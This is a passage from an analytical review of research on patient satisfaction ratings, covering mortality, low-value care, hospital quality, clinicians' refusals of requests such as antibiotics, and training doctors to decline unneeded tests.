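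The association held only for women. Women generally die at lower rates than men of the same age, but in the most satisfied quarter this advantage disappeared. The researchers had not predicted this and call it speculative. They suggest that women may encounter more low-value care because they use more care overall. They tested at least six other characteristics, including age, race and income, and found no such difference. In seven independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for gender (p = 0.01) about 7 percent of the time. If the difference is real, an explanation based on low-value care also has to account for why that care would harm satisfied women but not satisfied men.

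The 2019 study is only partly a replication because it reuses the survey years of the earlier mortality analysis and adds ten more. Response rates also fell from 66 percent to 48 percent over the period.

### Timing and cause of death

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, re-analyzed the data behind the 2012 mortality result and excluded people who died in the year they answered the survey. One co-author, Ron Hays, had earlier helped to test the CAHPS questions and so had some stake in their reputation. He presented the detailed results in a talk with a combative subtitle, Hays (2015), *Can patients be satisfied to death?*

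Xu and colleagues separated deaths that medical care can often prevent, known as amenable deaths, from those it usually can't, such as deaths from late-stage pancreatic cancer. Only 21 percent of the 1,287 deaths (about 270) were amenable. The hazard ratio for the most satisfied quarter was 1.26 for the other deaths, which was statistically significant, and 1.23 for amenable deaths, which was not. They stress this contrast because care can't explain the association if it can't change when patients die. But the two estimates are nearly identical, and the one for amenable deaths is less certain mainly because it rests on far fewer deaths. The categories also fit the original hypothesis poorly, because they sort deaths by whether good care could have prevented them, while Fenton and colleagues were concerned with deaths that unnecessary care might cause.

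The finding on timing is more damaging. More than half of the respondents had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale a year later, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. A single rating was therefore often a poor guide to a patient's care in the years before she died. People whose ratings were in the top quarter both years should have been the most exposed to any danger from care that pleases patients. Their hazard ratio for death, compared with people in the bottom quarter both years, was 1.09, and the difference could easily be chance. This group is smaller, and its members had to survive long enough to answer twice, so there could still be a moderate effect, but the result gives no support to a large one.

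When the five questions are taken separately, Hays reports a statistically significant association with death for only one, whether doctors spent enough time with the patient (1.17). The figure was 0.98 for listening carefully and 1.09 for clear explanations. Seriously ill patients would be expected to get more of a doctor's time, so this fits the illness objection fairly well. It also fits the possibility that doctors who spend longer with patients order more tests. There is no sign that listening to patients harms them, which matters because hospitals coach doctors to do it.

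### What the data leave out

Studies like these provide evidence on whether satisfied clients end up worse off and, indirectly, on whether pleasing clients is the same as serving them well. They can't show that linking money to ratings did any harm, because the ratings came from a national research survey about all the care a person had received from every provider over a year and can't be linked to any one doctor's pay. Jerant and colleagues found that the association did not differ significantly between 2000–2005 and 2006–2015, the period in which Medicare began to pay hospitals for scores. This is a crude test, since those payments began only in late 2012 and concerned hospital stays, while the survey covered all kinds of care.

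The data also don't show whether a doctor chose candor or compliance. For the man with the cough, they would include his clinic visit, his prescription spending and his rating of the year's care, but not his request for an antibiotic or whether the doctor agreed to it. If he rated his care highly and spent a lot on drugs, his doctor might have given in to him, or might have persuaded him to start blood pressure pills that he needed but hadn't wanted.

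Fenton and colleagues nevertheless suggest that relaxing incentives tied to patient satisfaction may encourage doctors to be truthful about subjects that upset patients, such as substance abuse or the risks of a treatment they have asked for. That may be right, but they observed neither the incentives nor the conversations.

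## Comparing doctors and hospitals: when ratings track clinical quality

Studies that follow individual patients can't fully separate the effects of care that pleases patients from those of illness, because the same person supplies both the rating and the outcome. Comparing doctors avoids much of this problem, since researchers can take ratings from some of a doctor's patients and measure the care that others received. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues did this for 100,743 American primary care doctors in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021).

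### Low-value care and ratings

The researchers took Medicare bills from 2008 to 2014 for a random fifth of the patients in its traditional program, and matched each patient to a primary care doctor. The average doctor had about 258 patients in the sample. They then searched the bills for eight services that do little good for certain patients:

- PSA tests, which look for prostate cancer, in men of 75 or older
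- Pap tests in women of 65 or older
- scans of the neck arteries in people with no sign of a stroke
- two hormone blood tests
- back scans for recent, uncomplicated back pain
- brain scans for an ordinary headache
- spinal injections for back pain

Some of these are common. Of the older men who qualified, 42 percent had a PSA test.

A doctor with frailer patients will have more bills of every kind, so the researchers estimated a model:

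log[p / (1 − p)] = αⱼ + βₛX

Here p is the probability that a patient of doctor j receives service s, and X stands for the patient's age, sex, chronic illnesses, neighborhood and other characteristics. αⱼ is how much more or less low-value care the doctor's patients receive than similar patients elsewhere. The researchers ranked the doctors by α and split them into ten equal groups. For the ratings, they used a separate Medicare CAHPS sample only 1.5 percent as large. Very few people were in both samples, so a seriously ill patient's own scans would almost never count toward the α of the doctor she rated.

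| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Tenth of doctors with the least low-value care | Tenth with the most |
|---|---|---|
| All health care | 9.160 | 9.125 |
| Personal doctor | 9.471 | 9.470 |
| Doctor's explanations, listening, respect and time | 9.545 | 9.493 |
| Getting a routine appointment soon enough | 8.594 | 8.581 |
| Getting urgent care soon enough | 8.933 | 8.963 |
| Being seen within 15 minutes of the appointment time | 6.540 | 6.092 |

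Apart from waiting time, the largest difference between any two of the ten groups on any question was 0.058 points, equivalent to one patient in 17 giving a rating one point higher. Several trends were statistically significant, but they ran in different directions, and with more than 100,000 ratings per question even a trivial trend can be significant. Each doctor had only two or three ratings, far too few to judge anyone individually, but each group had at least 13,000, so most of the chance variation cancels out.

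The exception is waiting time, and that result goes against the critics' argument. Patients whose doctors' practices provided the most low-value care reported more late appointments. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that disorganized or overloaded practices may order wasteful services in place of care that takes more time and thought. If so, doctors order some unnecessary scans because they are rushed, not to please patients.

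The study is good evidence that doctors don't earn better ratings by providing more low-value care in general. It is weaker evidence about how refusing a request affects ratings, partly because the eight services it counted don't include antibiotics or opioids, and few patients ask for a parathyroid hormone test. The primary care doctor also appeared on fewer than half of the bills for these services, so much of the low-value care came from someone else. That would weaken any link with the doctor's ratings, although the rating of all health care, which covers specialists too, varied just as little with the amount of low-value care.

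Patients shop around for doctors, which complicates the Philadelphia findings and could also make the ratings here more similar. People who like scans and people who dislike them may each have found a doctor who suits them. A doctor who became stricter about scans with her existing patients could still lose points. Using separate samples does not solve this problem, as the researchers acknowledge.

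Averages can also hide the effect of refusals on ratings. Suppose the strictest tenth of doctors refuse requests from 5 percent more of their patients than the most generous tenth do, and each refused patient rates the doctor one point lower. The strict doctors' average would be 0.05 points lower, no bigger than the differences in the table. But if all of those ratings fell from 9 to 8, the strict doctors' top-box score would be 5 percentage points lower. Sanghavi and colleagues compared averages, so they could have missed a penalty that matters a good deal to a doctor whose bonus depends on top-box scores.

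### Hospitals with better ratings

Comparisons of hospitals more often find that good ratings and good care go together. Jha, Orav and colleagues (2008), in *Patients’ Perception of Hospital Care in the United States*, compared the first national HCAHPS results, from 2,429 hospitals, with a quality score for each hospital. The score is the share of recommended steps the hospital took in treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia and in preventing complications of surgery.

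Hospitals in the top quarter for patient ratings scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter in all four areas. For heart attacks, the scores were 95.8 and 93.1 percent. Jha and colleagues call the relationship modest, which is fair, but the top-rated hospitals missed recommended steps in heart attack care roughly 40 percent less often (4.2 versus 6.9 percent).

Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2010), in *The relationship between patients' perception of care*, compared patients' overall ratings with technical performance in 927 hospitals. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.63. Squaring them gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which was about 2 to 40 percent.

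Results for patient outcomes are less consistent. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (Boulding, Glickman and colleagues, 2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days, even after adjusting for clinical performance. A later analysis of older surgical patients at 180 hospitals found no link between satisfaction and readmissions or major complications, but hospitals with higher scores had fewer deaths within 30 days and fewer minor complications (reported in Cardiovascular Business, *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates*).

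Among 25 US hospitals that treated 6,467 heart attack patients between 2001 and 2006, those with higher satisfaction scores had lower death rates, even after accounting for patients' risk and how well each hospital followed treatment guidelines. Patients may notice things that guideline scores leave out, such as whether anyone comes when they call. But with only 25 hospitals, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the result.

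Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies and concluded that better patient experience consistently goes with safer and more effective care. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, the evidence covered patients' health, medication use and screening, but was thinner on technical quality and medical errors. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that 77 percent of the 55 studies found a positive link, 22 percent found none and under 1 percent found a negative one. One study out of 55 would be nearly 2 percent, so these figures presumably count individual results, often several per study. Sanghavi and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Manary, Boulding and colleagues, *The patient experience and health outcomes*, for much the same conclusion as Doyle's review.

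The latest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is more tentative. It covers 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023. Seven found a consistent link between better experience and safer care, six found no link, and the other 17 found a link for some measures but not others. None found that worse experience went with safer care. No study was a randomized trial, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. They work for a charity that sells patient experience measurement, so they had no obvious reason to understate the link.

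None of the 30 studies found the reverse pattern, which supports the defenders. If hospitals generally had to choose between pleasing patients and keeping them safe, at least a few of the studies should have found a conflict. But most of them measured either patient harm or staff opinions of their hospital's safety, and hardly any of that involves telling patients something they would prefer not to hear.

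### Ratings that miss quality

The weakest results for ratings come from websites such as Healthgrades and Yelp, where anyone can review a doctor. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2017) compared ratings of 78 specialists on five sites with measures of their clinical performance and reviews by other doctors and administrators, and found no strong correlation. According to Becker's Hospital Review, between 5 and 32 percent of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the site. Since the bottom quarter is about 19 doctors, that is about one doctor on the worst site and six on the best. Choosing a quarter of the 78 doctors at random would identify about five.

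However, the sites agreed with one another. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers take this to mean the ratings measure something real but unrelated to performance. It could be friendliness or how well the front desk runs.

*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared heart surgeons' online ratings with their death rates after bypass operations in five states that publish those rates. Surgeons with high ratings had about the same death rates as surgeons with low ones. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass are uncommon, so a single surgeon's rate is unreliable, and the patients who died left no reviews.

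Other doctors' opinions agree with online ratings a little better. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, found no overall difference in ratings between 1,142 doctors named by their peers among "America's Top Doctors" and some 40,000 others, though ratings differed in four specialties. But *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews*, which covers 201,154 surgeons, reports higher typical ratings for those with a "Top Doctor" award. We can't tell from either comparison whether the awards reflect surgical skill or just reputation, which patients may also have heard about.

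Reuters Health's *Online doctor ratings may not match other quality measures* describes research in which website ratings matched neither formal patient surveys about the same doctors nor measures of clinical quality. People who review doctors online are a small, self-selected group, so the failures of website ratings should not be held against formal surveys.

Critics have also pointed to hospitals with high patient ratings and above-average death rates for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Medicare data showed more than 120 of them around 2011, according to California Healthline's *Patient Satisfaction Not Gauge of Hospitals’ Performance*. That was under 3 percent of the more than 4,600 hospitals in the data. Any two measures that don't match perfectly will produce some cases like these, and the count alone doesn't show whether there were more or fewer than you'd expect by chance.

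The Philadelphia data on prescribing are more troubling. *Physician Characteristics and Treatment Modalities in Relation to Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Berkovich and Leff, 2019) uses 154,416 ratings of 115 primary care doctors to compare each doctor's top-box score with how often the doctor prescribed certain drugs. Doctors who ordered more back scans for back pain did not have clearly different scores, in line with the Medicare results. There was also no significant link between scores and prescribing antibiotics for respiratory illness, the situation of the man with the cough.

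The p-value for that last result looks like a misprint. The table gives an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.19, which implies a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong) of about 0.04. The table instead lists 0.63, the same figure as in the row for sedatives, and 0.04 appears in the row for stimulants. If the standard errors are right, doctors who prescribed antibiotics more often for coughs and colds did score higher, by about 0.4 points on the top-box score for each extra prescription per hundred such visits.

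This is still weak evidence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, the researchers say their models fit poorly, and they describe no adjustment for counting the same doctor in up to four different years. They also could not match prescriptions to the ratings of the patients who received them. In the same data, doctors with higher scores had more patients up to date with colonoscopies and mammograms, about 2 percentage points more for every 10 points on the score. Well-liked doctors may be better at persuading patients to do things they would rather avoid. Or, as Berkovich suggests, the patients who ignored the advice may have moved to another practice.

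### Why the findings differ

Differences in survey wording seem to explain little of the disagreement between studies. AHRQ's distinction between experience and satisfaction suggests that questions about events should track quality better than overall ratings do. King and colleagues lean toward this explanation because all six studies that found no link with safety used only an overall rating. But so did five of the seven that found a consistent link. Of the 14 studies that asked about particular parts of care, two found a consistent link and 12 had mixed results. A study that tests ten specific questions will nearly always find a link for some and not for others, while a study with one rating and one safety measure can only find a link or not. At the hospital level, Isaac and colleagues found that overall ratings tracked quality well, and in the Medicare study both kinds of question showed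 equally little relationship with quality.

Hospitals differ in ways that improve ratings and care at the same time. In the data that Jha and colleagues used, 65.9 percent of patients gave a rating of 9 or 10 at the hospitals with the most nurses for their patient load, against 60.5 percent at those with the fewest. More nurses can mean both faster answers to call bells and more mistakes caught. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, a review, reports that 32 of 47 studies found better patient experience at hospitals with a better working climate, and 30 of 37 found better patient outcomes. So even if hospitals with higher ratings give better care, that doesn't establish that patients within a hospital reward good care.

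In an invented example, doctors at a well-staffed hospital refuse 20 percent of patients something they want. A top rating comes from 65 percent of the refused patients and 85 percent of the others, so the hospital's score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 = 81. Doctors at a short-staffed hospital refuse only 10 percent of patients, but top ratings come from 55 percent of the refused patients and 75 percent of the others, for a score of 73. Refusal lowers the share of top ratings by 20 points at both hospitals, yet the hospital that refuses more patients has the higher score. Both the defenders and the critics of satisfaction scores could be right, because the defenders are mostly comparing hospitals, and the critics are worried about what happens between one doctor and one patient.

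The choice of quality measure also tilts the results toward a positive link. Most of the positive findings concern recommended care, such as the standard steps in treating a heart attack, screening tests, and taking medication as prescribed. A hospital that is thorough, or simply does a lot, can do well on all of these and please its patients too. Few studies measure restraint, such as avoiding unnecessary care, and the largest that did found that ratings hardly changed with restraint. So there is much better evidence that well-rated hospitals do more of what they should than that they avoid what they shouldn't do, and candor often involves the latter.

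Safety and outcomes fall in between. Death rates were lower at better-rated hospitals in some comparisons, but they depend heavily on how sick the patients were. The link between ratings and safety may also arise because harm lowers ratings. One study in the review by King and colleagues found that patients who had been harmed by their care gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. Low ratings are therefore useful as a warning of harm, but this doesn't mean that hospitals can prevent harm by pleasing patients.

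Whether patients could see what was being measured explains more of the pattern. Patients know how long they wait, and waiting time was the only question on which low-value care made a difference. In one study that King and colleagues reviewed, hospitals' rates of safety problems varied with whether patients always got help and had their pain under control, but not with explanations of medicines or discharge information. Another found higher ratings on wards with fewer falls. *Patient Experience Shows Little Relationship with Hospital Quality Management Strategies* (Groene, Arah and colleagues, 2015) examined management work that patients mostly don't see, and found that it had little relationship with their experience. Bypass patients also can't see the most important part of the surgeon's work, because they are under anesthesia.

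Visibility isn't a complete explanation either. Few pneumonia patients know which steps the guidelines recommend, yet the best-rated hospitals still followed more of them, possibly because they were well staffed or well managed. But visibility does suggest which failures a survey will miss. If the doctor gives the man with the cough a useless antibiotic, his virus will probably clear up in a week or two anyway, and he may well credit the pills.

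## What happens to the rating when a clinician says no

To see how a single refusal affects a rating, researchers need to know what the patient asked for, whether the doctor agreed, and how the patient rated that visit. Comparisons between hospitals can't show this. A team at the University of California, Davis, including Fenton and Jerant, who worked on the studies of satisfaction and death, collected all three at one family medicine clinic between July 2015 and April 2016. Their data bear directly on link 1 of the critics' chain, the claim that clients rate professionals higher for pleasing them than for serving them well.

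### Requests at a family practice

In *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (2018), Jerant, Fenton and colleagues analyzed 1,319 visits by 1,141 adults. Right after each visit, patients reported whether they had asked for services such as a specialist referral or a blood test, and whether the doctor had agreed. They also answered six questions adapted from a CAHPS survey, including how well the doctor explained things and how they would rate the doctor from 0 to 10. Patients made a request in 68 percent of visits, and doctors granted 85 percent of the requests.

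Most ratings were high, so the researchers ranked the visits from 0 (lowest-rated) to 100 (highest-rated). They then compared patients whose doctors refused a request with patients whose doctors granted the same kind of request. *When Physicians Say No* (Magnan, Franks and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on the same visits, reports 228 refusals in all.

| Request refused | Drop in the visit's rank | 95% confidence interval | Refusals |
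|---|---|---|---|
| Other new drug | 20 points | 11 to 30 | 40 |
| Specialist referral | 20 points | 9 to 31 | 26 |
| Pain medication | 11 points | 2 to 20 | 48 |
| Laboratory test | 9 points | 1 to 18 | 42 |
| Antibiotic | no clear drop | | 10 |
| X-ray or other scan | no clear drop | | 48 |

These ranks compare visits, not doctors, and a small change in a patient's answers can produce a 20-point drop. Suppose 40 percent of patients give perfect marks on all six questions. Their visits share the ranks from 60 to 100, so each gets the average, 80. A visit marked one step lower on one question ranks just below 60. The results therefore show that refusals lower ratings, but not whether patients were furious or slightly let down.

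Refusals probably have only a modest effect on a doctor's overall score. Patients reported at least one refusal in 182 of the 1,319 visits, or about one in seven. If every refusal lowers a visit's rank by 20 points, a doctor who refused patients twice as often would have an average rank about 3 points lower. With only thirty surveys, chance alone would typically move that average by about 5 points.

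The antibiotic result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 29, so the average of ten visits has a standard error of about 9 points. A real penalty of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed. The scan result is more informative because doctors refused scans as often as they refused pain medication.

The study also did not check whether the refusals were medically right, which matters for link 1. A patient whose doctor refuses a referral she needs has good reason to give a low rating, and that rating would correctly reflect poor care. Patients also reported the refusals themselves, and the researchers counted requests that a doctor ignored or only partly met, so someone who already disliked a rushed doctor may have been more likely to report a refusal.

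### Who hears no, and who minds

Magnan and colleagues found that patients seeing their usual doctor had 39 percent lower odds of reporting a refusal than patients seeing someone else. Patients most troubled by their symptoms had about twice the odds of those least troubled. Patients who were skeptical of medicine, agreeing for example that home remedies are often better than prescribed drugs, also reported more refusals.

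Magnan and colleagues then compared ratings within the 182 visits that included a refusal. Patients ranked the visit 12 points higher if they saw their usual doctor, and about 12 points higher if they saw an experienced faculty doctor instead of a resident (a doctor still in training). Skeptical patients gave lower ratings, and people with more than a college degree ranked the visit 15 points lower than people who had not gone past high school. The researchers suggest that educated patients may have researched their request beforehand.

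Because this analysis left out the visits without a refusal, it can't show whether patients penalize a familiar doctor less for saying no. Patients tend to rate their usual doctor higher whatever happens in the visit, so familiarity may reduce the penalty or may simply raise every rating by the same amount. In either case, a doctor who treats strangers, as at the urgent-care clinic where the man with the cough went, tends to get a lower rating after a refusal than a patient's usual doctor would.

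### Antibiotics by video

Telemedicine allows a much larger test, because companies ask for a rating after every visit and record what the doctor prescribed. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) covered 8,437 visits for infections such as colds, which are mostly viral. Each patient saw one of 85 doctors, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and two-thirds of the visits ended with an antibiotic. Patients rated the doctor from zero to five stars, according to Advisory Board (2018).

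In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 47,695 rated visits at a company that trains its clinicians to explain why a patient doesn't need an antibiotic.

| | Martinez, 2013–2016 | Kambam, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits ending with an antibiotic | 66% | 15% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |
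| Five stars after another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 73% | 92.4% |

In both datasets, patients who left with an antibiotic were the most likely to give five stars, and those who left without a prescription were the least likely. Kambam and colleagues question whether gaps this small matter when more than nine in ten patients in every group give top marks, but the gaps may matter to a doctor judged on a top-box score or a percentile rank. Patients who got no prescription were about three times as likely to give fewer than five stars as those who got an antibiotic (7.6 against 2.3 percent). They were also more likely to give one star (2.4 against 0.1 percent).

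The more often a doctor prescribes antibiotics now, the more her satisfaction score may fall if she becomes stricter. If the gaps in the table are entirely due to the prescription, giving no prescription to the patients who received antibiotics would have lowered the top-box score by about 12 points at the first company (66 percent of 18) and 0.8 points at the second. Giving those patients another drug, such as a cough suppressant, would have lowered it by about 3 points and 0.3 points.

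Kambam and colleagues suspect that their company's training helps explain the smaller gap, though they note that their patients may have had lower expectations. Without a group of untrained clinicians at the same company, we can't tell whether the training made a difference. They also counted only visits where the clinician diagnosed a cold or bronchitis, so they would miss a clinician who placated a patient by diagnosing a cold as sinusitis and treating it.

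These studies test link 1 better than the family-practice study in one way, because antibiotics do little or nothing for most of these infections. Patients who rate the doctor higher for prescribing one are rewarding care that probably didn't help them. But the companies didn't record who had wanted an antibiotic, so some patients who didn't get one were never refused. The higher ratings may also reflect something other than the prescription itself. Patients with bronchitis were more likely to give five stars than patients with colds, and Kambam and colleagues wonder whether a more serious-sounding diagnosis makes people feel that the doctor believes them.

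*Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center* reports that patients at a hospital outpatient department in Sri Lanka who received antibiotics had about twice the odds of being satisfied as patients who received other drugs. Yet only 22 percent of the patients who received an antibiotic knew that they had. Most of them can't have been rewarding the doctor for the antibiotic itself, so something else about those visits must explain at least part of the difference.

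*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied adults with acute coughs in several countries and found that 95 percent were satisfied. Patients who expected or asked for an antibiotic were no less satisfied than others. Only those who had hoped for one and left without it were less satisfied, with 61 percent lower odds of being satisfied. Clinicians' guesses about whether patients were satisfied matched the patients' answers 89 percent of the time, but this was hardly better than chance because nearly everyone was satisfied (a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to avoid a bad rating may often be prescribing it to someone who would have rated her well anyway.

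Several differences could explain why refusing antibiotics seemed not to hurt ratings at the California family practice but lowered them online. The clinic had very few refusals. Half of its patients who made a request were seeing their usual doctor, while a telemedicine patient typically sees a stranger for about nine minutes about one complaint. The studies also classified patients differently. A patient who asked for an antibiotic and got a cough medicine counted as refused in the clinic study, but the telemedicine study grouped him with people who got "another drug", who give fairly high ratings. Getting no drug at all may annoy patients more than getting something other than an antibiotic.

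Research on medical practices doesn't all support the clinic's result, either. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, reports lower satisfaction in practices that prescribe few antibiotics and higher satisfaction among patients who received information and reassurance.

### Bad news

Doctors can disappoint patients with bad news as well as with refusals. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Chemotherapy at that stage can lengthen life and ease symptoms but almost never cures the disease. Yet 69 percent of the lung and 81 percent of the colorectal cancer patients did not report understanding that it was very unlikely to cure them.

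Patients who rated their doctor's communication in the top third had about 1.9 times the odds of holding the mistaken belief compared with those in the bottom third (95 percent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). This suggests that asking patients about communication instead of satisfaction doesn't avoid the problem. A patient can sincerely report that her doctor explained things well and still have misunderstood the most important fact about her treatment.

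The researchers didn't record the conversations, however. Some doctors may have been vague and earned better ratings for it. Or the doctors may have been equally frank, and hopeful patients may have both rated them generously and kept believing in a cure. The survey supports link 1 but doesn't settle it. It also gives some reason to suspect link 4, since some patients might have refused a grueling treatment had they known what it could do, but the researchers didn't test whether any would have.

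An experiment by Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion After a More Optimistic vs a Less Optimistic Message* (2015), removed much of this ambiguity. In it, 100 patients with advanced cancer watched two short videos in random order. In each, an actor playing a doctor talked to a patient with advanced cancer about treatment. Both doctors made the same number of empathetic statements, but one was more optimistic about the prospects for further treatment. The patients rated each doctor's compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). The median score was 15 for the more optimistic doctor and 23 for the less optimistic one.

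Since the same people rated both doctors, differences between patients can't explain the gap. Patients favored whichever doctor they saw second, but the order was random, so that effect balances out on average. This is good evidence that bad news lowers ratings even when the doctor delivers it kindly. It is less clear that honesty lowers them, because the more optimistic doctor wasn't necessarily lying. The patients were also watching a stranger's consultation, and might have judged their own doctor differently after months of treatment, or after she turned out to be right.

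### Ways to soften a refusal

Doctors seldom refuse a request with a flat "no." For *Getting to “No”* (Paterniti, Fancher and colleagues, 2010), researchers trained 18 women to play patients and sent them unannounced to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York, for 298 visits in total (I.M. Matters, 2010). The women asked for an antidepressant in 199 visits. The doctors refused 88 times but gave a flat "no" in only five cases (HealthDay, *Doctors Have Many Ways to Say 'No'*). In 53, they based the refusal on the patient's perspective.

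The women gave higher ratings to doctors who refused in this way than to doctors who refused outright or gave a purely biomedical reason. But they knew the study's design, and because they were only playing patients, they lost nothing when a doctor refused. The doctors also chose their own words, so the better-rated ones may simply have been more likable.

The review *Media, messages, and medication* describes three common approaches. For the man with the cough, the doctor could offer something else, such as advice on easing the cough (substitution), promise to reconsider if he is no better by Thursday (a contingency plan), or call him on Thursday to check (availability). With any of these, she can still tell him candidly that he probably doesn't need an antibiotic. An AI assistant could use at least the first two.

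In a 2001 study, the pediatrician Rita Mangione-Smith and her colleagues found that parents who expected an antibiotic and didn't get one were more satisfied if the doctor had given them a contingency plan. *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children* (Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) covered 1,285 visits to 28 clinicians in the Seattle area. Parents were 16 percent more likely to give the visit the highest possible rating (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 34 percent) if the clinician told them what would help the child feel better and also explained that antibiotics would not.

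This is encouraging for anyone who wants doctors to be candid without losing ratings, though the interval only just excludes no effect, and clinicians who explain more may be better liked for other reasons. Research on children's telemedicine has similar findings. In CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), longer visits were associated with better ratings only when the doctor didn't prescribe an antibiotic. Each extra six seconds raised the odds of five stars by 3 percent, or about a third for a full minute. Pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and had 50 percent higher odds of a five-star rating. In adults, however, Kambam and colleagues found that longer visits earned slightly better ratings whatever the clinician prescribed.

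Randomized trials provide firmer evidence on one compromise, the delayed prescription. The doctor writes the prescription but asks the patient to wait a few days and use it only if necessary. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared this with an immediate prescription:

| Trial | Satisfied, delayed | Satisfied, immediate |
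|---|---|---|
| Arroll and colleagues | 96% | 94% |
| Little and colleagues, first trial | 93% | 96% |
| Little and colleagues, second trial | 77% | 91% |

Only the gap in the last row is statistically significant. In both of the Little trials, but not in Arroll's, patients who had to wait were much less likely to believe that antibiotics work for such infections (60 against 87 percent, and 46 against 76 percent). Those patients may have learned something useful, but in one of the two trials they were also less satisfied. A fourth trial compared four kinds of delayed prescription with no antibiotic and found no significant difference in satisfaction. Because patients were randomly assigned to wait, these trials are strong evidence about delay, but they don't show how patients would react to a doctor who refused for good.

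### Training doctors to say no

A doctor can also recommend watchful waiting, which means holding off on a test and reconsidering if the symptoms persist. In a Dutch randomized trial, patients with unexplained symptoms accepted this approach, and their doctors ordered fewer blood tests. In an American observational study, doctors who advised watchful waiting were about 40 percent less likely to order a low-value test that a patient had requested. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted advice as watchful waiting only if the doctor recommended against testing for the time being, and a doctor who has just done that will rarely order the test.

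Fenton led two randomized trials of whether training could teach American doctors to refuse unneeded tests. In the first, published in 2016, his team assigned 61 residents at two clinics to a training group or a control group. People playing patients asked every resident for unneeded tests, such as an MRI scan for back pain, and coached only the training group on how to respond. Over the following months, other people playing patients made 155 unannounced visits with similar requests.

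The training changed neither what the residents said nor what they ordered. They ordered the unneeded test in 26.5 percent of visits, with about the same odds in both groups (odds ratio 1.07, 95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 2.32), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Curriculum for patient-centered counseling not linked to reduced low-value testing*. The interval is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds, partly because the researchers had planned on 190 visits. PCORI, the research institute that funded the trial, adds that some residents may have realized the patients were acting, and that trained residents may have passed on tips to colleagues in the control group.

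The mock patients rated the trained residents higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.8. The reason is unclear, because the researchers who analyzed the recordings found no difference in how the two groups communicated. The trained residents may have become warmer in a way the scoring missed, or the gap may be due to chance.

Fenton, Cipri and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging*, ran the second trial with 53 clinicians, nearly all experienced doctors, at ten clinics around Sacramento. Each clinician in the training group had three visits from an instructor who played a patient with back pain and then gave feedback. The instructors taught them to build trust, show empathy, and express optimism while proposing a plan without a scan. In a later test with a mock patient, the trained clinicians scored more than one standard deviation higher on empathy.

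Their real patients got about as many scans as before. Over the next year and a half, 15.7 percent of the trained doctors' back pain visits led to a scan within 90 days, against 17.3 percent for the control group. The small gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between the groups. In a secondary result, the trained doctors' patients got advanced scans for neck pain more often, but the researchers tested many outcomes, so this could easily be chance.

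The training may have failed because the doctors already knew most of what it taught. Doctors in both groups nearly always recommended a conservative plan to the mock patient, and they scored equally well on explaining watchful waiting. If they already knew what to say, they must have ordered scans for other reasons, such as worry about missing something or a patient who kept insisting.

Real patients' ratings didn't improve overall either, although mock patients had noticed more empathy. On a 100-point scale, the two groups averaged 88.6 and 88.8 across nearly 15,000 visits after the training. Adjusted for earlier scores, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 0.9, which rules out a large improvement. Only 267 ratings came from patients with back pain, too few to show whether the extra empathy helped when a patient wanted a scan. Both trials gave doctors new ways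 to refuse but didn't change their pay or surveys, so neither shows whether fear of a bad rating led to the scans they did order.

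## Opioids: prescribers' reports, hospital comparisons and the removal of the pain questions

Critics of satisfaction scores have influenced policy most clearly on opioid painkillers. When hospitals' HCAHPS scores began to count toward Medicare payment in 2012, they included a score for pain management. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, the survey asked patients who had needed medicine for pain how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often the staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain".

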